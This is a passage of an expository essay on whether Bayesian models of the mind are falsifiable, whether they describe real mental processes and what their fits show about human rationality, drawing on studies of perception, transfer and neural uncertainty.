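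Researchers can also adjust the utilities in a model. Football goalkeepers save more penalties if they wait to see where the ball is going, but they nearly always dive early. In 2009 Michael Bar-Eli, Ofer Azar and Yael Lurie suggested that a goalkeeper feels worse about letting in a goal if he stood still. Suppose, with invented figures, that waiting saves 30% of penalties, diving early saves 20%, and a goal hurts 1.3 times as much after standing still. The expected loss is then 0.7 × 1.3, or 0.91, for waiting and 0.8 for diving early, so diving early is the better choice. This explanation is plausible, but if goalkeepers had waited, a researcher could have called that optimal too by assuming that they cared only about goals. To test the explanation, researchers would have to measure the regret separately.

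### Can anything count against the approach?

Griffiths and colleagues think that critics who call the Bayesian approach unfalsifiable have confused a framework with a model. A framework, such as the theory of evolution by natural selection, is a set of tools for building models. An experiment can refute a particular model but not the framework. Scientists should judge a framework by whether it keeps producing successful new predictions or keeps needing repairs. Griffiths and colleagues also say that all models of the mind have many adjustable parts, which are easier to see in Bayesian models because modellers have to state them.

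Bowers and Davis replied that they were objecting to claims that Bayesian models are less flexible than others, and had never accused them of being more flexible. Both sides accept that the critical question is whether the framework is productive, but they disagree about how productive Bayesian models have been.

One of the best examples in defence of Bayesian models concerns information that passes from person to person. Suppose each person sees a line, remembers it imperfectly and redraws it for the next person. If the memory gets a weight of 0.8 and the prior a weight of 0.2, a line that starts 10 mm longer than people expect will be about 8 mm too long after one person and 1.1 mm too long after ten. Griffiths and Michael Kalish predicted that what people pass on should eventually match their prior, whatever information they started with. Lewandowsky and colleagues applied this idea by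 having a computer turn each person's answers into new questions.

Bowers and Davis had objected that any mechanism that biases memory towards existing knowledge could explain this kind of drift. It could, but a vague bias towards the familiar doesn't predict how spread out the final answers will be. If people answer by sampling from their posteriors, the final answers should have the same spread as the prior.

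### Missing mechanisms and missing rivals

A Bayesian model can also look better than it is because nobody has compared it with anything else. In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), the psychologists Matt Jones and Bradley Love complained that researchers rarely compare several Bayesian models of the same task, and that many of the models restate existing theories of how the mind works. Jones and Love said the models were so unconstrained because modellers mostly ignored evidence about mental processes and seldom based their assumptions about the environment on measurements. They called the attempt to explain behaviour from rational principles alone "Bayesian Fundamentalism".

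Chater, Goodman and colleagues (2011), in *The imaginary fundamentalists*, replied that no such movement existed. They said that Bayesian researchers cared about algorithms and the brain, paid close attention to the environment and compared models rigorously. Jones and Love (2011), in *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models*, thought some of their critics were inconsistent in saying that all Bayesian models are grounded in mechanisms but should be judged only at Marr's computational level.

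Griffiths and colleagues argue that Bayesian models should be judged as descriptions of the problem the mind is solving. They compare this to explaining how birds fly, which a physicist does with aerodynamics and a biologist with muscle and bone. Both explanations can be right, so it makes little sense to reject one because the other fits better. This is fair, but a model that describes only the problem doesn't predict how many milliseconds a judgement takes or how brain damage will affect it, so fewer findings can count against it.

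If researchers claim that people actually use detailed priors, however, simpler explanations are direct rivals. A student who knows only that men live to about 75 could answer the lifespan questions by giving 75 for anyone much younger, and the person's current age plus a few years for anyone near or past 75. Her answers would be close to the Bayesian ones, although she knows almost nothing about the distribution of lifespans. Lewandowsky and colleagues tested a two-memory model, which Bowers and Davis consider a "straw man". On the other side, Griffiths and colleagues cite a 2011 study of visual search by Wei Ji Ma and others that tested Bayesian models against seven non-Bayesian ones.

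A rival model can use probabilities without being Bayesian. Douven and Schupbach (2015), in *Probabilistic alternatives to Bayesianism*, recommend testing rules that give extra weight to good explanations. With the bags that are 70% red and 70% blue, Bayes' rule gives the mostly red bag a score of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 after one red chip, and the mostly blue bag 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the probability of the mostly red bag is 70%. A rule that favours good explanations might add 0.1 to the score of the bag that explains the chip better. The scores would then be 0.45 and 0.15, and the probability 75%. An experiment that only checked whether people moved towards the mostly red bag would support both rules.

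Ulrike Hahn's *The Bayesian boom* (2014) argued that these critiques were too general, because Bayesian models are too varied to share a single set of faults. That seems right, since even one model can deserve both praise and criticism. The Bayesian reader, for example, has a well-motivated prior for word frequency but a much looser treatment of letters. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* (2025) continued the argument, portraying the approach as an elegant theory that needs increasingly elaborate repairs.

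### Favourable tasks and convenient assumptions

Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?*, argued more specifically that researchers selectively report the tasks on which people do well and choose the assumptions that make the model fit.

Their main example of the first is a 2011 study by Jessica Hamrick, Peter Battaglia and Joshua Tenenbaum, in which people judged whether towers of blocks would fall. A model that combined Newtonian physics with slightly inaccurate perception closely matched their judgements. Marcus and Davis applied the same model to weights on a balance beam. Three weights 2 units from the pivot have less turning force than two weights 4 units away (6 against 8), so the side with two weights should go down. The model predicts that people will always be right on a wide range of such problems, given any reasonable amount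 of perceptual error. But children and many adults often just count the weights.

This refutes the broader suggestion that people generally apply Newtonian principles to physical reasoning, though not the model of the towers. Marcus and Davis would like researchers to study one domain in depth, including the tasks people do badly on, before moving on to another.

For the second charge they examined a 2012 experiment by Michael Frank and Noah Goodman. A speaker refers to one of three objects (a blue square, a blue circle and a green square) with a single word, and a listener has to work out which one. The model assumes that speakers choose words in proportion to how specific they are. "Circle" fits one object and "blue" fits two, so a speaker who means the blue circle will say "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third. A speaker who means the blue square will say "blue" half the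 time, because "square" also fits two objects.

If the listener hears "blue" and has equal priors, the odds are therefore 1/2 to 1/3 in favour of the square, or 60% to 40%. Frank and Goodman measured people's priors in a separate task, and with these priors the model predicts a bet of $43 out of $100 on the square and $57 on the circle. The model's predictions fitted people's bets almost perfectly. But a speaker who maximized expected utility would always say "circle" when she meant the circle. A listener who knew this would bet all $100 on the square, and a model based on this assumption would have fitted badly.

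The proportional rule is common in psychology, so Frank and Goodman did not invent it to rescue their model. Still, Marcus and Davis are right that the good fit depends on a speaker who doesn't always choose the best word, which makes it hard to present the fit as evidence that speakers follow Bayesian decision theory. The wording of the task may also matter. Participants who played the speaker had to divide $100 between the possible words, and on average put $67 on "circle". Marcus and Davis suspect that nearly everyone would have said "circle" if asked to pick one word.

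Marcus and Davis also challenge the likelihoods behind the everyday predictions. In the model, a person's favourite line is equally likely to come from anywhere in a poem, but most of the passages in a collection of favourites that they checked were first or last lines. The model also treats us as equally likely to hear about a film at any point in its earnings, but *The Dark Knight* took $158 million of its $533 million in three days. Allowing for this would lower the best predictions, so the students who seemed optimal would have been overestimating.

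These assumptions are false, but that doesn't mean anyone chose them to fit the data. Griffiths and Tenenbaum used the same simple likelihood for very different quantities and took most of the priors from public records. The criticism therefore weakens the claim that people's predictions are optimal more than it weakens the claim that people are sensitive to the different shapes of distributions.

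Goodman, Frank and others replied in 2015 that Marcus and Davis had misunderstood the role of optimality. They treat it as a working assumption that connects hypotheses about what people believe with predictions about what they do, and researchers can revise it if the evidence requires. This answers the charge that the models assume that people reason perfectly. But the more freely researchers revise the assumption, the less they can learn from a good fit about how well people reason.

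### The wrong kind of match

The philosophers Eberhardt and Danks, in *Confirmation in the Cognitive Sciences* (2011), found a problem even in models that fit well. In one of their examples, an experiment by Laura Schulz, Elizabeth Bonawitz and Griffiths, children heard about an animal that had the same symptom every day for a week. Each day it had felt scared and had also done a different activity. Children strongly preferred physical explanations at first, but more of them chose fear after hearing the story. The researchers compared the proportion of children who chose each cause with the model's posterior probability for that cause, and reported a good match.

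But the posterior is supposed to describe each child. Suppose it gives three hypotheses probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If every child has that posterior and wants to be right, all of them should choose the third. Researchers who look for 30%, 30% and 40% of the children to choose the three hypotheses are looking for something that a group of ideal Bayesians would not do. Eberhardt and Danks show that four claims cannot all be true, unless the posterior puts all its weight on the best answers:

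1. People update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.
2. They choose the option with the highest expected utility.
3. The experiment has given everyone the same priors and utilities.
4. The spread of answers in the group matches the posterior.

Experiments often find the fourth, so a Bayesian has to give up the second or the third. Eberhardt and Danks consider competition as a reason to give up the second. Suppose there is a 75% chance that food is at one place and a 25% chance that it is at another, and 100 animals must share whatever they find. If 75 go to the first place and 25 to the second, each can expect 1% of the food, and none would gain by switching. Probability matching therefore makes sense for foragers. But the children were not competing, since one child's knowing the right answer took nothing away from the others.

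Griffiths and colleagues instead propose that each person draws one sample, or very few, from the posterior, which can be sensible when a mistake matters little. Eberhardt and Danks find it odd that a mind would carry out a difficult calculation and then fail at the easy step of picking the highest probability. This objection is weaker against sampling, because someone who has drawn one sample has no list of probabilities to pick from. Sampling also predicts that people will choose the most probable answer more often when more is at stake. Testing the proposal properly requires repeated choices from the same person, because one choice from each of many people shows only how the group behaves.

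The third claim could also be false. Suppose the model has a prior of one-third for a cause, and the evidence favours that cause by 3 to 1, so its posterior is 60%. A child who picks the more probable cause will choose this one if her own prior was above 0.25. The group will therefore match the posterior only if exactly 60% of the children had priors above 0.25. If all their priors were between 0.3 and 0.4, every child would choose it. A researcher who explains the match by differences in the children's priors also has to admit that the experiment did not control what people believed beforehand.

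### Separating the parts

Even if people do combine a prior, a likelihood and a loss function, different combinations can produce the same behaviour. Consider two people who estimate a quantity, each with a prior centred on zero:

| | Prior variance 4, noise variance 1 | Prior variance 16, noise variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 0.8 × true value | 0.8 × true value |
| Standard deviation of the estimates | 0.8 | 1.6 |
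| Average estimate after the experimenter adds noise of variance 4 | 0.44 × true value | 0.67 × true value |

Their biases are identical, but their answers to the same stimulus vary by different amounts, because each person multiplies her own noise by 0.8. Stocker and Simoncelli used this kind of difference to recover people's priors for speed.

But answers can also vary for other reasons. If the first person also moved the pointer clumsily, adding errors with a standard deviation of about 1.4, her answers would vary as much as the second person's. The last row of the table shows another way to distinguish them. Noise in the stimulus, such as the scattered dots in the experiment with the ridge, adds the same amount to both people's uncertainty. If both allow for it, the estimates of the person with the narrower prior will now be pulled much further towards zero, which the experimenter can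 see from average estimates alone.

A loss function can also have the same effect on estimates as a prior. Suppose the first person's estimates are now all 1 unit lower. Her prior might be centred on −5 instead of zero, which would lower every estimate by 0.2 × 5. Or her prior might still be centred on zero, but she might weigh overestimates about 6.6 times as heavily as underestimates of the same size, with losses that grow in proportion to the error. Adding noise of variance 4 separates these explanations too. The shift should grow to about 2.8 units if the prior causes it, but only to about 1.7 if the loss function does.

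That test works only because we assumed that the loss depends on the size and direction of the error. If the loss can also depend on what is true, some combinations of prior and loss lead to the same choices, however much the noise varies. For example, one person might have a prior of 0.1 for rain and mind getting wet nine times as much as carrying an umbrella for nothing, while another has a prior of 0.5 and minds the two equally. If they agree about how reliable forecasts are, they will make the same decision after every possible forecast, because expected loss depends on the product of probability and loss. To tell them apart, we would have to ask them how likely rain is, or offer them a bet in which getting wet doesn't matter.

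Whether researchers can recover the parts of a model depends on the experiment and on what they assume. In 2014 Luigi Acerbi, Ma and Sethu Vijayakumar proposed a way to check this before collecting data. They found that researchers could recover a slow-speed prior fairly reliably from experiments on the perception of speed. For judgements of time intervals, some experimental designs worked much better than others. But a reliably recovered prior is only the best-fitting one within the assumed kind of model. The real explanation might still be a different kind of mechanism, like the two flicker channels that Hassan and Hammett favour.

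### Giving up optimality

Some of these problems come from using one model to claim both that people have certain beliefs and that they reason as well as possible. In 2017 Sean Tauber, Daniel Navarro, Amy Perfors and Mark Steyvers proposed separating the two claims. An optimal Bayesian model sets a standard, so its prior and likelihood should come from the problem or the environment. A descriptive model expresses a psychological hypothesis about what people believe. Researchers can estimate its prior from people's answers, but they shouldn't then conclude that those people reason optimally.

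The students overestimated pharaohs' reigns, so a model based on the historical records fails to predict their answers. A model with a prior fitted to those answers would show what they believed about reigns, but its good fit wouldn't show that their beliefs were accurate.

Under this proposal, researchers would no longer be tempted to adjust the prior to preserve the claim that behaviour is optimal. They would treat a Bayesian model like any other psychological theory, comparing it with rivals and penalizing it for unnecessary parameters. In 2023 the philosophers Vincenzo Crupi and Fabrizio Calzavarini reached a related conclusion. They blamed many of the field's troubles on its reliance on rational analysis, but thought a modified Bayesian cognitive science could avoid these faults.

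Psychologists who use a Bayesian model only as a description lose one kind of explanation. According to Eberhardt and Danks, an optimal model is meant to explain behaviour in two steps: the behaviour is rational, and evolution or learning leads people to behave rationally. A descriptive model lacks the first step. Psychologists might use one to explain that faint objects look slow to people because they expect slow movement, but not that people see this way because it keeps their errors small. To establish that, someone would have to measure how fast things really move and show that the expectation reduces errors.

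Researchers who fit the prior to behavioural data also can't predict behaviour in a new task from the task alone, an ability Stocker considers the main attraction of assuming optimality. They can still make a demanding prediction by estimating the prior in one task and using it unchanged in another.

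## Does a successful Bayesian model describe what happens in the mind?

Researchers sometimes estimate a person's prior in one task and use it to predict her behaviour in another. Whether a successful prediction shows that the prior exists in her mind, and not only in their equations, depends on how much they intend the model to describe.

Suppose Rosa has to guess where a coin has landed in a pond. She knows where earlier coins landed and can see the splashes around this one. A researcher who calls her Bayesian might mean only that she guesses as if she were following Bayes' rule. A stronger claim is that her mind represents a prior and a likelihood, with one state that reflects where coins tend to land and another that reflects how reliable splashes are. The strongest claim is that her mind also combines these states roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Her mind could represent both without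 combining them this way. For example, Rosa might know that the splashes are unreliable but ignore this and guess out of habit.

### Realism and instrumentalism

Rescorla defends realism, the view that when a Bayesian model explains behaviour well, we have good reason to think it is roughly true. On this view, the mind has priors and posteriors something like the model's, and they cause the person's estimates. Instrumentalists treat the model as a tool for predicting which estimates follow which signals. Rescorla counts the philosopher Ned Block among them, as well as Matteo Colombo and Peggy Seriès, who wrote about the question in 2012.

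Rescorla argues for realism by comparing Bayesian models with theories in physics. Physicists believe in subatomic particles because theories that include them explain so much, and Rescorla thinks the success of Bayesian models is likewise a reason to believe they describe what happens in the mind. Some philosophers don't believe in the particles, but most instrumentalists about Bayesian models do, so they need a reason to treat psychology differently.

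Block's reason is that "evolution is a pro-instrumentalist mechanism". Natural selection favours animals that behave in accordance with Bayes' rule, whatever goes on inside them. As an example, Block cites an experiment on pea plants that Efrat Dener, Alex Kacelnik and Hagai Shemesh published in 2016. They split each plant's roots between two pots with the same average nutrient level, but kept the level constant in one and varied it in the other. The plants grew more roots in the constant pot when the average was high and more in the variable pot when it was low.

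This behavior would maximize expected utility, given a suitable utility function. Suppose, to simplify, that a plant survives only if it gets at least 3 units of nutrients. If the average is 2 and the variable pot supplies either 0 or 4, the constant pot never supplies enough, while the variable pot does half the time. If the average is 4 and the variable pot supplies either 2 or 6, the constant pot always supplies enough, while the variable pot still does only half the time. Yet a pea plant has no nervous system, so it presumably doesn't represent averages or uncertainty. Block concludes that our perceptual systems might also follow Bayesian norms without representing probabilities.

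Rescorla agrees that the plants have no credences, but denies that they are a good comparison. The roots respond to objective probabilities, but so could a simple machine whose output depended on how often a coin landed heads. Anyone can also redescribe an object in Bayesian terms. Rescorla adapts an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which we could say that a lectern stays still because it wants to be in the best place in the universe and is confident that it is already there, but this would add nothing to the physical explanation.

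More importantly, nobody has built a Bayesian model of root growth. Dener and colleagues did not propose a prior or a likelihood for the plants, so there is no model to test. The slow-speed model of motion, by contrast, accounts for many illusions with one prior. Rescorla also cites a 2018 model of how people steer towards a target they can no longer see. It explains why they overshoot more when visual information about their own movement is poorer, and why they stop short of distant targets.

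This reply deals with the plants but not with Block's underlying point. Evolution and learning select for good estimates, whereas nothing selected the universe for behaving as if it contained electrons. We should therefore expect near-Bayesian behaviour from any mechanism that works well, so the success of a Bayesian model is weaker evidence about what is inside the mind than the success of physics is about electrons. Rescorla accepts that evolution could have produced a mind that only simulates Bayesian inference, but sees no reason why it would favour one, and reasonably asks instrumentalists for a rival model that explains as much. Rivals already exist for some illusions. The theory of two flicker channels explains why faint patterns can look faster, which a slow-speed prior can't explain, although the theory covers far fewer illusions than the prior does.

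### Priors that move

Rescorla's second argument is based on how practice changes people's responses. After practice with an unusual direction of light, fast-moving lines or a shifted cursor, people responded as if their priors had moved towards what they had experienced. A realist can say that the priors did move, while an instrumentalist has no obvious reason to expect that particular change. Block answers that whatever simulates the effect of a prior might also simulate the effect of changing it, but Rescorla asks for an explanation of how it would do this.

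One candidate is reinforcement learning, in which rewards strengthen successful responses, but it cannot explain every case. In a 2011 experiment by Frederike Petzschner and Stefan Glasauer, people's estimates of distances in virtual reality were biased towards the average distance in the session, although they got no feedback after a few practice trials.

A simpler mechanism, such as a running average of recent trials, might still produce that bias, and such an average could also explain how people responded to the shifted cursor. *Previous Motor Actions Outweigh Sensory Information in Sensorimotor Statistical Learning* reports that people who had to combine visual clues from several trials to find a hidden target relied more on their own previous decisions than on the clues. What they learned did not carry over to a second context with a slightly different prior.

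### Testing a new combination

In *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, Maloney and Mamassian (2009) argued that near-optimal performance is a weak test of whether a Bayesian model describes what happens in the mind. A person could also reach it by learning a separate response to each situation, as in a look-up table. They suggested testing instead whether people can transfer what they have learned to a new situation.

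Suppose two people throw coins into a pond, and Rosa guesses from the splashes where each coin landed. The accurate thrower's coins land around the middle of the pond with a variance of 1, and the wild thrower's with a variance of 4. Narrow splashes locate a coin with a variance of 1, and wide ones with a variance of 4. Rosa practises with the accurate thrower and wide splashes, where the best guess is 20% of the way from the middle of the pond to the centre of the splashes, and with the wild thrower and narrow splashes, where it is 80% of the way.

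In a new case, the wild thrower's coin makes wide splashes. If Rosa has separate states for the thrower and the splashes, she can combine them immediately and go 50% of the way. If she has only learned a response to each familiar combination, she has no response for this one and would need more practice with feedback.

In 2014 Yoshiyuki Sato and Konrad Körding ran a test like this, and people passed. According to *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* (Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues, 2020), people first practised with one prior and two levels of visual uncertainty, then learned a second prior with only one of those levels. When the other level returned, without feedback, they immediately gave the visual information a different weight than before.

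Kiryakova and colleagues made the task harder. Twenty-six people searched for a hidden octopus, using a cloud of eight dots as a clue. The positions of white and black octopuses followed different priors, and people learned both at once. After three blocks of trials, the researchers introduced a more scattered cloud. For the octopus with the narrower prior, the ideal weight on the dots should have fallen from about 0.47 with the medium cloud to 0.18 with the new one. People did not give the new cloud significantly less weight. In a second experiment, the researchers told people that one kind of octopus varied more in position than the other. This time people relied less on the new cloud, but still far more than they should have.

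That failure is hard to interpret, because people also gave the dots too much weight in a third experiment that included every cloud from the start. They may have combined the right kinds of information but misjudged how reliable each was. In *Are we really Bayesian?*, Lin, Do and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two problems with a transfer score. They estimated each person's own prior and uncertainty, then used these to predict how much the weight on the clue should change in a new combination. The score is the actual change divided by the predicted one. If Rosa should reduce her weight from 0.8 to 0.5 but reduces it only to 0.65, she scores 0.5.

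Their participants did the coin task online, and the researchers repeated each experiment with new people. The scores were:

| What was new | Original experiment | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar thrower with splashes familiar from the other thrower | 0.46–0.59 | 0.50–0.52 |
| Splashes of a width between two familiar ones | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Splashes wider than any seen before | 0.35 | 0.40 |

People did not find out where the coin was in the new trials and did not improve during them, so they were transferring earlier knowledge. But a full Bayesian would score 1 in every row. The scores for in-between splashes did not differ significantly from 1, though they varied so much between people that this is weak evidence of perfect transfer.

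A plain look-up table would score 0, so it fails too. The Bayesian model also fitted better than three alternatives, in which people used only the splashes, learned a straight-line rule or remembered individual coins. Lin and colleagues suggest that people may learn a procedure that approximates Bayesian inference well within the range of their experience and less well outside it. Their suggestion fits the results, but it is a more modest form of realism than the claim that a person can combine any prior with any likelihood.

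Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, used the opposite strategy and changed the prior and the costs while keeping the best response the same. This is possible because different priors and costs can lead to the same choices, as with the two people who always agreed about when to take an umbrella. Suppose Rosa moves from a dry town, where she wears a suit, to a rainy one, where she wears a waterproof jacket and so minds getting wet less. If the two changes cancel out and she had learned only when to take an umbrella, she could go on as before. But if she decides by combining a prior with costs, she would probably do worse for a while, because she would know about the jacket at once but learn only gradually about the rain, and so would leave the umbrella at home too often.

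Sohn and Jazayeri looked for this relearning in two tasks that researchers had explained with Bayesian models. They found that people behaved like the second kind of learner when timing intervals, but not when adjusting to a rotation between their movements and what they saw. So a successful Bayesian model may describe how people do a task, or only the result.

### What counts as computing with Bayes' rule?

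Xue and Rahnev, in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, propose a stricter test, which is whether the best model of a task includes a step that applies Bayes' rule, even if that step uses an inaccurate prior or the wrong rewards. They recommend simple tasks with many conditions. For example, people could judge the tilt of a pattern under 64 conditions that combine four priors, four sets of rewards and four levels of contrast. The most relevant data so far concern people's confidence in what they have seen. Several comparisons favour models in which people judge confidence from the strength of the evidence, without working out a probability. Xue and Rahnev call these results preliminary.

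Some sampling models would fail this test, even though they are meant to approximate Bayesian inference. Rescorla's more permissive realism allows approximate calculations. It has to, because exact conditionalization is often intractable, including when people learn words and causes, as *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate* points out. The interesting question is therefore which approximation people use.

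The answer affects what we can conclude from the model about any one person. Bonawitz and Griffiths (2026) make this point in the title of their paper, *Considering psychological mechanisms can change the interpretation of Bayesian models*. A procedure they described with two colleagues in 2014 illustrates it. A learner holds one hypothesis at a time. When new evidence arrives, she keeps her hypothesis with a probability equal to the likelihood of the evidence under that hypothesis, and otherwise draws a new one from the posterior.

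Suppose half of a group of children start by believing that a bag of chips is 70% red, and half that it is 70% blue. They then see one red chip. Of the whole group, 35% believe in the red bag and keep that belief, and 15% believe in the blue bag and keep that. The other half choose again, and 70% of them, or another 35% of the group, pick the red bag. In total, 70% of the group now believe in the red bag, which matches its posterior probability. But each child holds only one hypothesis, so it would be wrong to say that every child has a credence of 0.7. The children would still need some way to draw from the posterior, but only when they chose again.

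### Uncertainty in the brain

If people do have priors and posteriors, the brain must represent them without listing a separate probability for every possible distance or speed. In one theory, each neuron responds most to a particular value. The average of these values, weighted by how much each neuron fires, gives the estimate, and the total number of spikes gives its reliability.

Suppose that when Clara saw and felt the wooden block, sight produced 40 spikes with an average vote of 55 mm, and touch produced 10 spikes with an average vote of 53 mm. Together they make 50 spikes with an average of 54.6 mm, the same estimate that Bayes' theorem gave. The neurons would combine the two signals correctly just by adding spikes. *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex* (Orbán, Berkes and colleagues, 2016) developed a different theory, in which patterns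 of activity are samples from a probability distribution. Activity should then vary more when a person is less certain what she is seeing.

Experimenters can often measure uncertainty in neural activity, but this doesn't show that the brain uses it. *Quantitative dynamics of neural uncertainty in sensory processing and decision-making* describes a computer model that decoded activity in a touch area of the brain while animals compared vibrations. The decoded uncertainty was higher when the animals made mistakes. But this could happen even if nothing in the animals' brains kept track of the ambiguity, because ambiguous activity would mislead an animal as well as a computer.

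The strongest evidence comes from human memory. Zhou, Curtis and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic working memory representations in human cortex guide behavior*, had people remember a direction of motion and report it repeatedly on each trial, which gave a probability distribution for a single memory. They decoded another distribution from scans of areas at the back and top of the brain. The two distributions had similar shapes on individual trials. If one was lopsided, the other tended to be too. There would be no clear reason to expect this if each memory consisted of a single direction. The result supports the claim that people represent their uncertainty, but not the claim that they combine it with a prior.

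Evidence about priors is more mixed. *Bayesian Computation through Cortical Latent Dynamics* (Sohn, Narain and colleagues, 2019) found that when monkeys reproduced time intervals, their expectations warped how the frontal cortex represented those intervals. To use invented figures, intervals of 600, 800 and 1,000 milliseconds might be spaced in the brain as if they were 650, 800 and 950. A later stage could then read off an estimate that already leaned towards the average. This is good evidence that the prior affects the brain's response, but the prior might exist only in how the brain maps signals to estimates. It would then be hard to say whether the brain represents a prior or has learned which estimate works well for each signal.

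*Selective encoding of priors for flexible categorization but not Bayesian inference* reports a clearer mismatch. Visual responses in the frontal eye field, an area that helps control eye movements, did not fit the predictions of a Bayesian ideal observer, even in a task where behaviour did. Another area might have done the Bayesian calculation, but the result is a reason not to assume that sensory circuits are Bayesian by default.

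Neural measurements can also give a model's settings some independent support. *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference* describes earlier work which found that people whose parietal cortex represented sums of money less precisely tended to rely more on their priors and to avoid risk. A Bayesian model predicts this, and the researchers could measure the noise in the brain without inferring it from people's choices.

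### How literally do researchers take their models?

Many researchers never say whether they are realists. Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse*, tried to find out from 6,858 quotations in 210 articles published between 1983 and 2025. Three language models rated each quotation from 0, for pure instrumentalism, to 100, for strong realism. Kucuk and colleagues developed and checked the models' instructions using 251 other quotations that one human expert had labelled.

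The most common category was "weak realist", with 68% of the quotations. The name is misleading, because the category covers scores from only 11 to 27, below the category for people sceptical of realism. Under the instructions, it also included sentences that merely described or applied a model. So most of the quotations committed their authors to very little about the mind. Kucuk and colleagues also say the articles lean towards instrumentalism.

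Articles about perception and movement scored 39.2 on average, and those about higher cognition scored 30.4. Both averages are on the instrumentalist side of the scale. Few authors were consistent, since about 60% of the articles contained quotations from four or more of the seven categories. Some of this variation may be reasonable, because a researcher can believe that people represent uncertainty without believing that they apply Bayes' rule to it.

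The three language models ranked the articles in nearly the same order, but they agreed poorly about quotations near the middle of the scale. They may also share biases from their training, and with only one expert, the researchers could not measure how much human experts would agree with one another. The difference between the two fields is more convincing than the exact scores, because it changed little when the researchers left out any one model.

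## What does a good or bad fit show about human rationality?

Even if the realists are right that some Bayesian models roughly describe what happens in people's minds, we can't directly conclude that people are rational, although Bayes' rule is a standard for good reasoning. Nor can we directly conclude from the cab problem or the Linda problem that people are irrational.

### Is nearly Bayesian close enough?

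Levy argues that even completely successful versions of current Bayesian models could not show that people are rational by the Bayesian standard. That standard requires credences to obey the probability axioms exactly and to change exactly by conditionalization. Exact calculation usually takes too long for a mind, so modellers assume that people approximate it. But a process that approximates Bayesian inference can neglect base rates, stay too close to an anchor and commit the conjunction fallacy. So even if such a model fits well, it describes a mind that breaks the rules. For example, if people misjudge the ball and the cannonball because they simulate only part of the scene, the model explains their fallacy without showing that their judgment is rational.

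Levy objects to the obvious reply that people are approximately rational and that no one could expect more of a brain. Levy thinks "approximation" is the wrong word for most Bayesian models of the mind, because they don't fit either of its usual meanings. A physicist approximates the orbits of several planets when she knowingly uses a method that takes less work and is good enough for her purposes. People also call a method an approximation if it comes very close to the right answer under known conditions. In most Bayesian models of the mind, the person isn't trying to save effort on a Bayesian calculation, and the procedure stops far too early to come close. For example, a leading model of how people judge towers of blocks assumes "only one or a few samples", whereas physicists run a simulation a great many times.

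A few mental samples can be enough to make a choice fairly well, even when they are too few to estimate a probability accurately. Suppose a tower has a 75% chance of falling, and someone imagines five times what will happen to it. Her estimate of the probability will typically be off by about 0.19, and she would need nearly 1,900 simulations to reduce that error to 0.01. But if she only has to say whether the tower will fall, and goes with the majority of her five simulations, she will pick the more probable answer about 90% of the time. She will be right about 70% of the time, compared with 75% for a perfect Bayesian.

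A small sample doesn't have to make her incoherent either, since she could reuse the same five simulations for every question. But if she runs five simulations for "it will fall" and five new ones for "it will stay up", the two credences will typically add up to about 0.27 more or less than 1. As with Ann's rain tickets, a bookmaker could then make a guaranteed profit of about 27 on tickets that pay 100. With 100 simulations for each question, the profit would be about 6.

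Levy is right that such a model doesn't show that people meet the Bayesian standard. But if approaching coherence brings some of its benefits, as Staffel argues, it is also worth knowing how far people fall short, and we could estimate that with a model that has a measured number of samples. If a mind approximates Bayesian inference in something like the statistician's sense, people's answers should move towards the Bayesian answer when they have more time or when more depends on being right. If they don't, the resemblance to a statistician's algorithm is superficial.

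A mind that passed this test would do so only for some problems. Ashraf Abdelbar and Sandra Hedetniemi proved in 1998 that, on a standard assumption in computer science, even finding a hypothesis whose probability is close to the highest is intractable when the structure of the problem is unrestricted. Modellers therefore have to say which problems a mind can approximate well. In *Approximating Bayes?*, Levy (2025) considers three possible meanings of the claim that the mind approximates one computation by carrying out another, and finds problems with all of them. Levy thinks this casts doubt on the usual method of starting from the ideal solution and working down to the mental process.

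Even an exact fit would not show that people reason rationally unless Bayesian norms are the right ones. Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, argue that the Bayesian approach is no more rational than other ways of explaining how minds deal with uncertainty. For instance, someone who prefers the bets with known chances in Ellsberg's urn fits a model with imprecise credences better than a Bayesian one, and she is not obviously making a mistake.

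### Irrational beliefs in a Bayesian brain

The philosopher Daniel Williams once argued that there was little reason to think ordinary people form beliefs in a Bayesian way. *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain* (Tappin and Gadsby, 2019) challenged his evidence, and Williams accepted in *Response to Ben Tappin and Stephen Gadsby* (2019) that his arguments had been no good. Single experiments are weak evidence for a claim like his, because modellers can often adjust a Bayesian model to fit the results.

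Williams (2020), in *Epistemic Irrationality in the Bayesian Brain*, proposes asking instead why a mind might form beliefs badly, and identifies four possible sources of irrationality. First, processing information takes resources, which encourages shortcuts. Second, evolution doesn't always produce the best design. Third, people's wishes can influence their beliefs. Fourth, some errors do more harm than others, so natural selection may favour a mind that leans towards the less harmful error, such as mistaking a stick for a snake.

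When one mistake would be more harmful than another, a person can guard against the worse one without holding an irrational belief. Just as John should take the treatment even though he is probably healthy, the walker can sensibly jump away from what she thinks is probably a stick. Her belief becomes irrational only if the danger raises her credence above what the evidence supports.

Wishful thinking is harder to separate from Bayesian decision-making if a modeller treats a belief as something the mind chooses for its consequences, much as perceptual models choose a single estimate. Suppose John's evidence makes it 80% probable that he is ill. Being wrong either way would cost him 5 units, but believing that he is healthy gives him 4 units of comfort. The expected utilities are:

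Believing he is healthy: 4 − (0.8 × 5) = 0

Believing he is ill: −(0.2 × 5) = −1

Suppose John maximizes expected utility by believing he is healthy, although the evidence suggests he is not. A model with his utilities and probabilities could fit his denial perfectly, and the denial would count as optimal. *Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) presents a computational model of motivated reasoning that builds on earlier Bayesian accounts of belief formation. If a model like this succeeds, it will help explain wishful thinking without showing that wishful thinking is a reasonable way to form beliefs.

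### Can an experiment show that people reason badly?

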